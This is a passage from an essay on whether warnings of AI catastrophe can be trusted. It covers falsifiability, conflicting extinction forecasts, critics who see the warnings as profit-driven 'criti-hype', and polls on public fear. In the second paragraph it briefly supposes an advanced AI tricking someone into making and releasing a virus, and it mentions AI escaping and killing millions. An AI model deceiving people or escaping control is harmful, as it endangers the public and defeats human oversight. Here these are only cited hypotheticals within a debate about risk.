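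*Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, cites Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute. She says that scientific claims must be open to disproof, or they resemble religious arguments. The article contrasts predictions of AI doom with Musk's plans for Mars, which anyone can check by asking whether he has a working ship or a lander.

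Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that researchers already ask AI assistants which laboratory experiments to run, so a much more capable system could trick someone into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks the practical work is far harder and compares it to building Lego without instructions. People can test parts of this disagreement, for instance by measuring how much AI helps a novice with harmless laboratory work. But Larsen still gives no date that people could check, and neither do many of those offering reassurance. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from an AI that escapes and kills millions.

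Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that such forecasts carry much information. In her book *Prophecy*, she writes that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". The Irish Times reports that a group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a study of 89 superforecasters and other experts gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100.

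One group's question covered an extra century and included disasters that left survivors, but that is unlikely to explain an eightyfold difference. Véliz is right that nobody should treat either number as a measurement. But not knowing which group to believe is no reason for calm, because giving each equal weight puts the risk at about 15%. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, so she accepts that some forecasts are better than others. Even their figure, about one chance in 260, would justify precautions that cost less than 0.38% of what people stand to lose.

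She also argues that frightened people may hand over power in exchange for a promise of safety. In the polls of September 2026, people who were afraid of AI mostly wanted outsiders to supervise the companies, which makes this somewhat less worrying. It would become more worrying if governments let the same few companies write the rules.

### Critics who point to profit

Jones calls these warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that also advertises how powerful the technology is. Ball thinks alarm could work as salesmanship even when the speaker is sincere, and Véliz suspects that for some people it is partly marketing. This argument would apply even if every forecast came true on time, because a company can profit from an accurate warning too.

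A commercial motive for warning about AI is easiest to believe in people who still have something to sell. Amodei runs a company that raises money on the promise of powerful AI, and Hubinger works for it. But Coxon had resigned, and Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Alarming the public also costs the industry money. Birnbaum reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen were among those who put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections to support AI-friendly candidates and light regulation. They would have less need to do so if public alarm were good for business. A company might still gain by impressing investors with the danger while paying to avoid the laws that voters want in response.

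Marcus complains that talk of imminent AGI strengthened the companies, but he accepts that most campaigners meant well. To support his complaint, he quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the campaigners have been wrong in almost all their predictions because they expected politicians to respond sensibly to careful arguments.

Mock's criticism is sound about politics but too sweeping about technology, because *AI 2027* did not overestimate the pace of measurable progress by much. Marcus's argument does not depend on that criticism. A correct forecast of powerful AI would attract investors at least as well as a mistaken one, so if he is right, better calibration would not have helped. But he has no comparison, because nobody knows how much less the companies would have raised if campaigners had kept quiet. He was also writing in April 2026, before the same kind of warning had led most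 Americans to back independent safety standards.

### When listeners hear one source

Jones groups Coxon, Hubinger, Gates, Zuckerberg and Altman as "Tech Bros". *Russell's Teapot*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, says AI chief executives are flooding the public with predictions that nobody can disprove, including "Yudkowskian fears of human extinction", though Yudkowsky runs no AI company and wants all of them to stop. In Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender objects that the press gives wide-eyed attention to the industry's boosters and doomers while ignoring outside critics. The magazine adds that boosters and doomers are less distinct than they seem, since both say the technology is powerful.

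Toner and Krueger feared this spillover, but here it runs from the companies to the researchers, and mostly without a missed AI deadline. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) had already described the people who warned about AI as deeply divided factions. Some feared the distant future, others were alarmed by chatbots and deepfakes already in use, and others were after revenue. Listeners who treat these factions as a single group will blame each for the others' mistakes.

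The critics still have a point in not counting every insider as a separate witness. People who join an AI laboratory usually already believe that AI will be extremely powerful, and they then spend years among colleagues who agree. Resigning removes the financial motive but not the shared assumptions, so ten former employees who agree may be little better evidence than one.

Many people who distrust AI companies still fear what the companies make. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% of adults must have been in both groups. Quinnipiac asked only about company leaders, so the poll cannot show whether the distrust extended to researchers. Jones thinks the people warning him are hype men, yet he calls the threat "very real" and mentions AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical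 infrastructure. A campaigner could probably still win his support for regulation, but would struggle to get him to act on the next warning that gives a date.
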